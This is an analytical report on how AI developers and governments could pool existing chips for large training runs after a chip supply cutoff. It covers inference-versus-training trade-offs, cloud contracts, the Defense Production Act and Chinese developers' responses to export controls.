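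Within one country, leases are more likely to cause delay. A company that rents space depends on the building's owner for access, floor protection and approved movers. NTT, which owned the building in Sacramento, ordered Musk's team to stop after the team had loaded four racks. Chips in rented buildings may also belong to a cloud company or serve as security for a loan, so the developer would need several parties to agree before moving them.

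## Competition from inference for the same chips

A developer that wants more chips for a training run can first take them from its own experiments. At the three companies Epoch AI has studied, final training runs accounted for only 10–23% of spending on research computing. If the developer needs more chips than its experiments use, it would have to take them from inference, which was already short of capacity in 2026.

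### How developers divide their chips

Research and development (R&D) uses computing power for much more than the final training run that produces a released model. Developers also test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

| Developer and period | Computing for R&D | Computing for inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
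| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |

The first three rows rest on press reports. For example, Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. The 2026 figures are more reliable because they come from the accounts Anthropic filed in October for its public share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went to R&D and an estimated third or less to serving customers. R&D kept the larger share even though Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

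Final runs take a small part of the R&D share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that they made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, and without those models it falls to about 12%. All three figures are shares of spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share of the computation actually performed is probably somewhat higher.

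These figures are also averages over a year, while a final run is concentrated in a shorter period. If a developer uses 10% of its yearly R&D capacity for a single final run of 100 days, the run occupies 37% of that capacity while it lasts. Stopping every experiment would then allow a run 2.7 times as large. If several models share the 10%, each run is smaller and could grow by a larger factor.

Forecasts for the end of 2026 imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will each use nearly 6 million H100e. If half of that goes to R&D, a single final training run on the same pattern would occupy about 1.1 million at each company and leave 1.9 million for experiments and other R&D. Adding 500,000 H100e to the run would take about a quarter of that remainder without reducing the capacity that serves users. OpenAI has left room for a larger run before. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 took less training compute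 than GPT-4.5, although the company's total capacity was growing about fourfold a year.

However, the chips used for experiments are not spare, because experiments show a developer which methods will work at full scale. A very large run without these experiments is more likely to produce a disappointing model. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may be able to skip some of this work by copying what the leaders have found, though their three cases are too few to settle it. The leaders cannot do this because no one is ahead of them. Experiments would also become more valuable after a cutoff, because better methods would be one of the few remaining sources of progress.

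Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI points out that the developers may have no power to reassign those chips to research. Microsoft's capacity for serving OpenAI's models this way may have been as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

### Demand in 2026

Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them has been growing 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The demand figure comes from Google's token counts and an outside estimate for all providers. Neither source gives the size of the models used, and a small model needs far less computing per token than a large one, so demand for computing has probably grown more slowly than demand for tokens.

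For the supply side, Epoch AI modelled what 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, could do if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters. The answer depends enormously on how much text the model has to read before it replies:

| Input per request (tokens) | Output (tokens per second, all chips) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
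| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI's estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could meet even the highest estimate if requests were short, but not if most came from AI agents, which work through long tasks and reread large files.

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that inference capacity for AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated computing speed could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because newer chips are better at it. A cutoff would end both the growth in chip numbers and the gains from newer chips, so further growth would have to come from software improvements.

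The price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, even though new chips were still arriving. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. In the third quarter its compute bill reached $9.9 billion, and its revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Sacra, which analyses private companies, says Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of short-term capacity that cost more than its usual contracts.

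Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage is temporary, because it came from sudden success in a single use, software development, and because a trillion dollars or more of data center investment is coming. A cutoff would remove the second reason, since the data centers would be built without new chips to fill them.

The remaining supply would be the backlog of chips sold but not yet running, equal to about 40% of the running stock. If demand grew tenfold a year and each token took as much computing as before, it would absorb that backlog in less than two months. Prices would then have to rise until enough users gave up or switched to smaller models. Demand would probably not keep growing at that pace, because better models and falling prices have driven much of the growth, and a cutoff would slow both.

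### What a chip-hour is worth

The choice between training and serving users is a comparison at the margin. Moving one more chip from inference to training pays if:

**revenue lost per chip-hour < expected gain from the better model per chip-hour of training**

The left side is easier to estimate. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew at a steady rate over the year, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e, it averaged about 900,000 and paid roughly $2.07 for each H100e-hour. Adding the 30% rise gives an assumed rental price of $2.70 for 2026. Diverting 500,000 H100e for 100 days then forgoes:

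500,000 × 2,400 hours × $2.70 ≈ $3.2 billion

The user would earn that much by renting the chips out. At 30% utilisation, the chips would perform about 2.6×10²⁷ FLOP in that time, five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

A developer that diverts chips from serving its own customers loses more revenue than the chips cost, because it sells tokens at a markup. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion between August and December 2025 on $4 billion of inference computing, or $1.50 for every dollar spent. Anthropic earned at least $5.50 for every dollar in the first half of 2026, if serving customers accounted for no more than a third of its compute bill.

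| Alternative use of the chips | Revenue per H100e-hour | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Renting them out | $2.70 | $3.2 billion |
| Serving users at OpenAI's 2025 ratio | About $4 | About $5 billion |
| Serving users at Anthropic's 2026 ratio | About $15 | About $18 billion |

The loss in the last row is too high for a realistic diversion. At $2.70 an hour, Anthropic's inference spending would have covered about 250,000 H100e on average in that half-year, so it did not have 500,000 to divert. A developer would also drop its least profitable work first, such as free accounts and heavily discounted plans, so it would lose less per chip than the average.

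While chips are available to rent, a developer does better to rent them than to turn customers away. A cutoff would close the gap between the rental price and what a chip can earn, because anyone who could earn $15 from a chip-hour would bid far above $2.70 for it. The cost of the training run would then rise from the figure in the first row of the table towards the figure in the last.

The gain from a better model is harder to predict, and a fixed stock of chips changes its nature. Today a better model brings in new customers, and the developer buys chips to serve them. After a cutoff it could not, so the model would have to earn more from each chip-hour, through higher prices or more valuable work. If a chip-hour in the diverted fleet earns the same as any other, its price cancels out and the break-even point is:

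**rise needed in revenue per chip-hour = (chips diverted × days of training) ÷ (chips serving users × days the model stays in service × chance of success)**

Suppose a developer serves users with 3 million H100e and a new model would stay in service for a year. Diverting 500,000 H100e to train it for 100 days pays off if revenue per chip-hour rises by at least 4.6%, or by 9% if the run has only a 50% chance of producing a better model. With 1 million H100e serving users, the required increases are 14% and 27%, so the run is easier to justify for a developer with a larger business.

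Two things could change these numbers. A larger model needs more arithmetic for each token, so part of any price increase would cover the extra computing. But rivals would also be short of chips, so a leading model might stay ahead for more than a year.

Neither training nor inference should crowd out the other entirely. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend comparable amounts of compute on the two, provided they can substitute one for the other. They can train a small model for longer, which reduces the compute needed to run it, or train less and have the model use more compute on each answer. If one use took much more compute than the other, a modest increase in the smaller could save more compute than it added.

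### Freeing chips without losing users

Moving inference to older chips would free newer ones for training. This works for short questions to small models. It is poorly suited to agents, because newer chips have a larger advantage in agentic work than in rated speed, so an H100e of old hardware does less of that work than an H100e of Blackwell. Older chips are also a small share of the stock, and most are presumably already in use. Owners can still keep old machines in service longer. Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centers because it could not buy servers fast enough, according to CNAS.

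More efficient inference software could free more chips. If it lets each chip serve *g* times as many users, the same service needs only 1/*g* of the chips, so a 1.5-fold gain would free 1 million H100e from a fleet of 3 million. Epoch AI's model suggests that some room for such gains remains. It estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips could in theory generate about 640,000 tokens a second for requests with 8,000-token inputs, but only 400,000 once the model is adjusted to match real tests. Some of that gap comes from unavoidable communication between chips.

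Providers have probably already made the easiest improvements to inference efficiency. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, which raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. Epoch AI thinks most major providers already do this. Past efficiency gains have not freed many chips, because users responded to cheaper tokens by using more of them. CNAS notes that surging demand has outweighed the gains. To free chips for training by making inference more efficient, a developer would also have to limit usage.

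Smaller models would need less computing power per user. Epoch AI expects a chip shortage to push everyday users towards them, while those who can pay keep the best models. The loss of quality might be brief, since methods are improving quickly enough for small models to catch up with today's frontier models. Training those small models also takes chips, but far fewer than training a frontier model.

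Rationing is the fastest way to free chips from inference. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours in 2026, and a developer could set its limits to free as many chips as possible. In Epoch AI's model, raising the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts output 40-fold, so limiting very long requests would free far more capacity than cutting the same number of short ones. But the longest requests often come from programmers, who are among the best customers.

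Those peak-hour limits also imply that chips are less busy at other times. If average demand were 75% of the peak, a fleet of 3 million H100e would have 750,000 idle on average, though almost none at the busiest hour. Low-communication training could use chips that had to return to inference every morning, but an ordinary synchronised run could not. In a shortage, this idle capacity would shrink as users who hit limits during the day moved their work to the night.

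Reinforcement learning suits these hours better, because a chip that serves users by day can generate attempts at night with the same software. If half of a 500,000-H100e run went to reinforcement learning, and four-fifths of that half went to generating attempts, as in INTELLECT-2, chips borrowed from inference could supply up to 200,000 H100e.

### Whether users would outbid training

Developers have a financial reason to keep chips serving users. They have signed long contracts for computing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. A developer that cut service to free chips for a training run would lose revenue immediately but still owe its computing bills, and any gain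 from the new model would be months away. Investors might not cover the shortfall, because many invested expecting growth that a cutoff in chip supply would end.

Providers are more likely to lose customers in a national cutoff than in a global one if those customers can switch to foreign services that are still expanding. In a global cutoff, other providers would be short of chips too.

The case for using the chips for training rests on competition between developers, and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 supports it. In the same half-year, the company limited its customers' use at peak hours and used most of its computing for R&D. It could have eased those limits by cutting research and chose not to. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a plan to have AI improve its own development and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. By his account, the company also had $131 billion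 on hand, about seven times the highest estimate of forgone revenue in the example. But Anthropic expected more chips every month when it made that choice, whereas a developer with no new supply in sight would be turning customers away permanently.

Competition between developers keeps chips in training only while each developer fears that the others will get ahead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could agree to slow down and prove it by disclosing how they use their chips. In the paper's illustration, research on more capable models falls from 66% of computing to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. A government could reserve chips for training it considered vital to national security, or it could protect services that hospitals and businesses depend on.

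The low break-even figures and the record of 2026 both suggest that the largest developers would keep chips on a frontier run for at least the first year. They could take most of those chips from experiments and get part of the rest through rationing.

Chips outside those companies would be harder to get. Activant Capital, an investment firm, estimates in *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) that inference takes about two-thirds of all AI computing. Inference also takes more than half of CoreWeave's fleet. Two-thirds of the running stock is about 23 million H100e. A developer who rented 500,000 of those would take about 2% and might barely move the price, but one who wanted 5 million would take more than a fifth and have to outbid many paying users.

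Owners can also take back rented chips. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. After a cutoff, SpaceX could use that right to demand a much higher price or to take the chips back for its own training run.

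## Who could bring the chips under one control

Companies that own AI chips often rent them to competitors. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all have cloud contracts with Google, so Google could not use all its chips for one training run without breaking those contracts. A developer that wanted more of the existing chips would have to rent them or merge with a company that controls them. A government could also order companies to make them available.

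### What cloud contracts allow in an emergency

Most large cloud contracts are private and their terms vary, but they generally take one of four forms.

| Arrangement | What the customer gets | What the owner can do after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of a site or cluster for several years | Exclusive use of particular machines | Very little until the lease ends, unless it includes a right to terminate early |
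| Reserved capacity | A guaranteed amount of computing, often for one to three years | Raise the price or refuse to renew when the period ends |
| On-demand rental | Machines for as long as the customer keeps them running | Raise the price or turn away new requests |
| Spot rental | Spare machines at a discount | Take them back almost at once (Amazon gives two minutes' warning) |

Cloud contracts usually have a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from obligations that a war or disaster prevents it from meeting. A cloud company could rely on this clause if it had promised a cluster whose chips never left Taiwan, but it normally could not use it to take back working chips from a customer. It could instead break the contract and pay damages, which might be worthwhile if the value of a chip-hour had risen several-fold, though a court might order it to keep supplying the customer.

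A long lease prevents outsiders from using the chips, but it makes pooling easier for the tenant, who can usually switch machines from serving users to training without asking the owner. The tenant's own customers may have contracts that guarantee a level of service. If the tenant breaks them, the usual remedy is a credit on the customer's bill, so losing customers is a bigger risk to the tenant than compensating them.

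### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, a rival of Anthropic, in February, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, equal to about 300,000 H100e, and Anthropic was to have them within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Colossus 1 holds just under 1% of the world's running stock of AI chips.

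Under the terms in the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. Over the full term, that would total nearly $45 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

If the original fee covered only Colossus 1, it would come to:

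$15 billion a year ÷ (300,000 H100e × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.70 per H100e-hour

That is about twice the $2.70 rental price assumed earlier for 2026. At $2.70, Anthropic could have rented about 630,000 H100e for the same money, so it paid a premium unless its part of Colossus 2 was larger than all of Colossus 1. Epoch AI also suspects a large premium. ActuIA, an AI news site, argues that SpaceX charged too little, because its AI business lost about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But that loss presumably includes the cost of developing xAI's own models, so it is a poor measure of what the chips were worth to a tenant.

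Anthropic urgently needed more chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had planned for tenfold annual growth, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold rate in the first quarter. SpaceX had chips to spare. According to Willison, Musk wrote that the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2 before it leased out Colossus 1. ActuIA reports that xAI's chips had been running at about 11% utilisation. If that is right, xAI could have done a training run 2.7 times as large with the same chips by raising utilisation to 30%.

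The deal shows that a large block of chips can pass from one rival to another within weeks. But Anthropic said the extra capacity would let it raise its usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). At least some of the chips therefore went to serving users instead of a larger training run. SpaceX could give up Colossus 1 because it was filling Colossus 2 with newer chips, but after a cutoff, an owner that rented out a training cluster could not replace it.

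Another weakness is that either company can leave on 90 days' notice, so the tenant could lose its cluster before finishing a 100-day training run. Musk also publicly reserved the right to take back the computing capacity depending on how Anthropic's AI behaves.

### Mergers and joint runs

A merger would remove the risk of a rival taking its chips back. SpaceX gained control of roughly 600,000 H100e when it bought xAI, but the purchase didn't create a larger pool because SpaceX had no comparable fleet to add. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have a much greater effect, since together they may now use about a third of the running stock of chips.

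American law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the authorities and wait at least 30 days, and a contested review can take a year or more. The merged company might also need its cloud suppliers' consent to take over the leases, and some of those suppliers, such as Google, would be its competitors.

Two developers could instead stay separate and train one model together, each contributing chips and receiving a copy of the model. American courts usually judge joint research by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. The partners would have a weaker legal case if they also agreed how many chips each would withdraw from serving users. Such an agreement would reduce supply in a market already short of capacity, much as a cartel does.

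Companies that train a model together would also have to share secrets. With data parallelism or DiLoCo, each partner's site would normally hold a complete copy of the model, and both companies' engineers would probably see the training code, the model's design and some of the data. Giving each company only some of the layers would hide part of the model, but data would then have to pass between the companies throughout every batch. Renting is simpler because the tenant can keep its methods largely to itself, though it still has to trust the owner of the building.

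### What the Defense Production Act allows

The US government could override some of these obstacles with the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the law's two main powers to compel companies.

The priorities power lets the government require a company to fulfil one contract before all others. Agencies use it regularly, including for software and IT services. The Pentagon could use it to get computing time from a cloud company ahead of other customers. A contractor with a priority order generally has to pass the priority on to its suppliers, so a developer training a model for the Pentagon could claim capacity from several cloud companies at once.

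The allocation power goes further, letting the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as national defense requires. The government used it to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but has barely used it since. Federal rules allow orders that make a company reserve capacity, take or stop a particular action, or keep a particular use below a maximum. Such orders could, for example, require Microsoft to reserve a fifth of its AI chips for a government training run, or limit how many chips anyone could use to generate video.

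No court has settled whether the allocation power in the Defense Production Act covers computing capacity. The closest test came in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein's main legal question was whether the government can demand a product that a company does not sell. Lawfare reports that the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

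Computing time is an easier case than a model without restrictions because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already sell it. Federal rules let a company refuse a priority order for a service it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Meta could make that argument about chips it keeps for itself, but SpaceX would find it harder after renting out Colossus 1. Courts might also hesitate to let the president redirect a whole industry under a broadly worded law. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs partly because of such doubts.

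According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A global cutoff would make both findings easy to support.

Congress let the government's power to seize property under the Defense Production Act expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government could tell owners how to use their chips but could not simply take them for a federal data center, so linking clusters where they are would be easier than moving them. The law reaches only companies under American jurisdiction, but chips equivalent to roughly 25 million H100s are running in the United States.

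As of early December 2026, most of the law is set to expire on 11 December. Congress had extended it from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026), and the extension became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Unless Congress extends it again, agencies will not be able to issue new priority contracts. They could arguably still place priority orders under some existing contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress has let the law lapse before, for about two months in late 2025 and for most of a year in 1990–91, but has always renewed it.

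Members of Congress also want to narrow these powers. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would allow their use only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A war over Taiwan would probably lead to such a declaration, but an accident at a single chip supplier might not. A June proposal published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit government control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. That is long enough for a 100-day training run but not for a program meant to last through a cutoff of several years. Grabow (2026) objects to the law more generally in *The Defense Production Act*, arguing that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidise favored industries.

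The Defense Production Act (DPA) protects companies from damages when they break a contract to obey a DPA order. This protection has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A cloud company ordered to give its chips to a government training run could therefore use it as a defense if the customers it had to disconnect sued.

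The Defense Production Act also lets competitors cooperate under government-approved agreements, which give them a defense against antitrust claims. In June 2026, a Pentagon official, Michael Cadenazzi, said he wanted companies to use such agreements to "essentially collude" on supply problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Five days earlier, President Trump had issued the finding that the law requires before such agreements, that threats to national defense might exist, citing limited production capacity and weak supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). That finding concerned weapons, but a similar one could give rival AI developers legal cover for a joint training run, though it would not make them willing to share their methods.

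### Proposals for a national project

Some people want the government to lead AI development. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build human-level AI. He expected companies to join through arrangements like those between the Pentagon and its weapons suppliers. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest Defense Production Act priority rating for AI equipment.

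Such a project could leave the chips with their present owners and pay to use them. Its main advantage for pooling would be to end duplicate training runs. If five developers were each about to train a similar model, their combined chips could support one run up to five times as large. A single organisation might also find it easier to protect the finished model from theft.

One objection to a national project is that it could provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would see an American project as an attempt to dominate it and might respond with sabotage. A cutoff would increase this danger because nobody could replace destroyed chips. A single large site would also be an easier target than several linked ones. A national project would give a few officials and executives control of a very powerful technology.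 It could slow research too, since separate laboratories try different methods and some of their staff might refuse to work for the government.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China takes this course. It nationalises its AI research in 2026 and builds a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. A collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, soon uses almost half of the country's AI computing capacity, and more than 80% of new chips go to the Tianwan site.

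This is a scenario, not evidence that China could or would do it. Known Chinese sites are far smaller than the one it describes. The imagined site also depends on a continuing supply of new chips, which are much easier to direct to one place than chips already installed elsewhere. In a complete cutoff, China would have to take working hardware from its own companies.

### Would scarcity lead owners to share or to hoard?

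A cutoff would make a larger pool of chips more valuable. When frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, a developer that keeps pace doubles the size of its runs in about five months, so it has little reason to join a rival just to double them. If new chips stop arriving, joining a rival could be one of the few ways left to double their size.

The cutoff would also stop leading developers from increasing their share of the world's chips through new supply, as they have done. In an illustration published in May 2026, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's computing capacity and that their capacity grew a third faster than the total. They would have two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. They could reach those shares by taking most of the new supply, without taking chips from anyone else. If the stock were fixed, every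 chip they gained would have to come from another company.

Owners would respond differently depending on their business. CoreWeave and Oracle mainly rent out chips, so higher prices would encourage them to sell to whichever developer could pay most. Google, Meta and SpaceX also train their own frontier models, so they would probably keep their chips and might take back some of what they rent to rivals. Together, these three owned about two-fifths of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

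Developers that had fallen behind would have the most reason to combine their chips, because together they could overtake the leader. The leader would have less reason to join a shared training run, since its partner would end up with a model as good as its own. Partners could still disagree over who controlled the resulting model, and getting a merger approved could take longer than the training run.

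If governments do not intervene, a cutoff is therefore more likely to produce several larger pools than a single one. Developers would first use the chips they already control, then bid for capacity as other customers' contracts expired over the next one to three years. A war would make governments more likely to allocate chips themselves, which could bring rivals' chips together much sooner.

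## What Chinese developers did when their chip supply was restricted

The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers are the closest real example of companies training models through a supply cutoff. They have pooled some chips, mostly by keeping Nvidia chips for training and using Chinese chips to serve users. They seem to have gained more by finding additional chips and by training good models with less computation.

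### The controls from 2022 to 2026

American policy tightened overall but changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | The US extends the controls to the A800 and H800. Nvidia later offers China a slower chip, the H20 |
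| December 2024 | The US restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, which most AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April–July 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20, then says it will allow them again. It also says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | The US agrees to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
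| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries |

The first rule made pooling harder. It restricted only chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the links between chips. The H800 did 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

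The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. For H100s, that gives:

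12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) ≈ 750 chips

The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers as well as to single sites, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting 500 H100s at each of several sites and joining them into one cluster. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for some American-owned users.

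Nvidia had begun tightening its own terms before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that a rack of B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the black market. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia.

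### Stockpiles and the division of work

Chinese companies stockpiled chips while they could still buy them. In November 2023 Tencent's president said the company had enough Nvidia chips to develop at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model. Such a stockpile can delay the effect of the restrictions, but it cannot support several years of rapid growth.

Huawei's chips add to the supply, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many it can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that the Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026.

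Developers have also divided work between Chinese and foreign chips. Tencent said in November 2026 that Chinese chips support inference in its cloud (Hart, 2026, *Huawei Ascend 910C Closes Gap With Nvidia H100*). This suits the hardware fairly well because, by Hart's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C has only 60–80% of the H100's 16-bit speed but has more memory, at 128 gigabytes to the H100's 80.

Software is another reason to keep Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they have no choice.

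Tencent did not say how many Nvidia chips this arrangement freed, but the possible gain is limited. Suppose American-designed chips make up 65% of a developer's capacity and Chinese chips the other 35%, and the developer has been using half of each type for training. If it moved all inference to the Chinese chips, training could use 65% of capacity instead of 50%, a one-time increase of 30%, provided the Chinese chips were enough to serve its users.

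### What a large Chinese cluster looks like

Huawei's Horinger data center is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used Huawei's chip sales and satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate that it operates about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. Together, these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of Colossus 2.

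| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (H100e) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 946 |
| Power per H100e (kW) | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| Capital cost per H100e | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| Projected capacity (H100e) | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

The figures for Horinger and Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026). Each H100-equivalent at Horinger takes two and a half times as much power and money as one at Colossus 2, so the gap in computing capacity is much wider than the gap in electricity.

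Power does not seem to limit the site. Its four finished buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT equipment, but Epoch AI expects them to use only 216 megawatts once the fourth is running. It assumes about a quarter of the racks will be empty, in line with the reported occupancy of data centers in the area.

If Huawei put every chip at Horinger on one training run, the result would still be smaller than Grok 4. The Ascend 910C does floating-point arithmetic in 16 bits, at about half its 8-bit rating. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, the site would deliver:

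81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 2×10²⁶ FLOP

Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in training. Horinger probably serves many customers, so a real training run there would get only some of its chips. Pooling several such sites could produce a larger run, but Horinger alone holds about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

### Renting abroad and smuggling

Chinese companies got access to newer chips than they could legally import through foreign data centers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips, including 1 million through overseas cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The institute expected the overseas figure to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it made that forecast before the November rule.

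Estimates of China's total compute vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts remote access and puts the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Neither estimate shows how much of the rented capacity was used for training.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expected the biggest Chinese internet companies to double their leasing of overseas data center space between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, not counting the hundreds of thousands of GPUs they rent from Western cloud companies. The New York Times reported, for example, that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

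Smuggling brought other chips into China itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e by the end of 2025, less than half of its median estimate of the true total. Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

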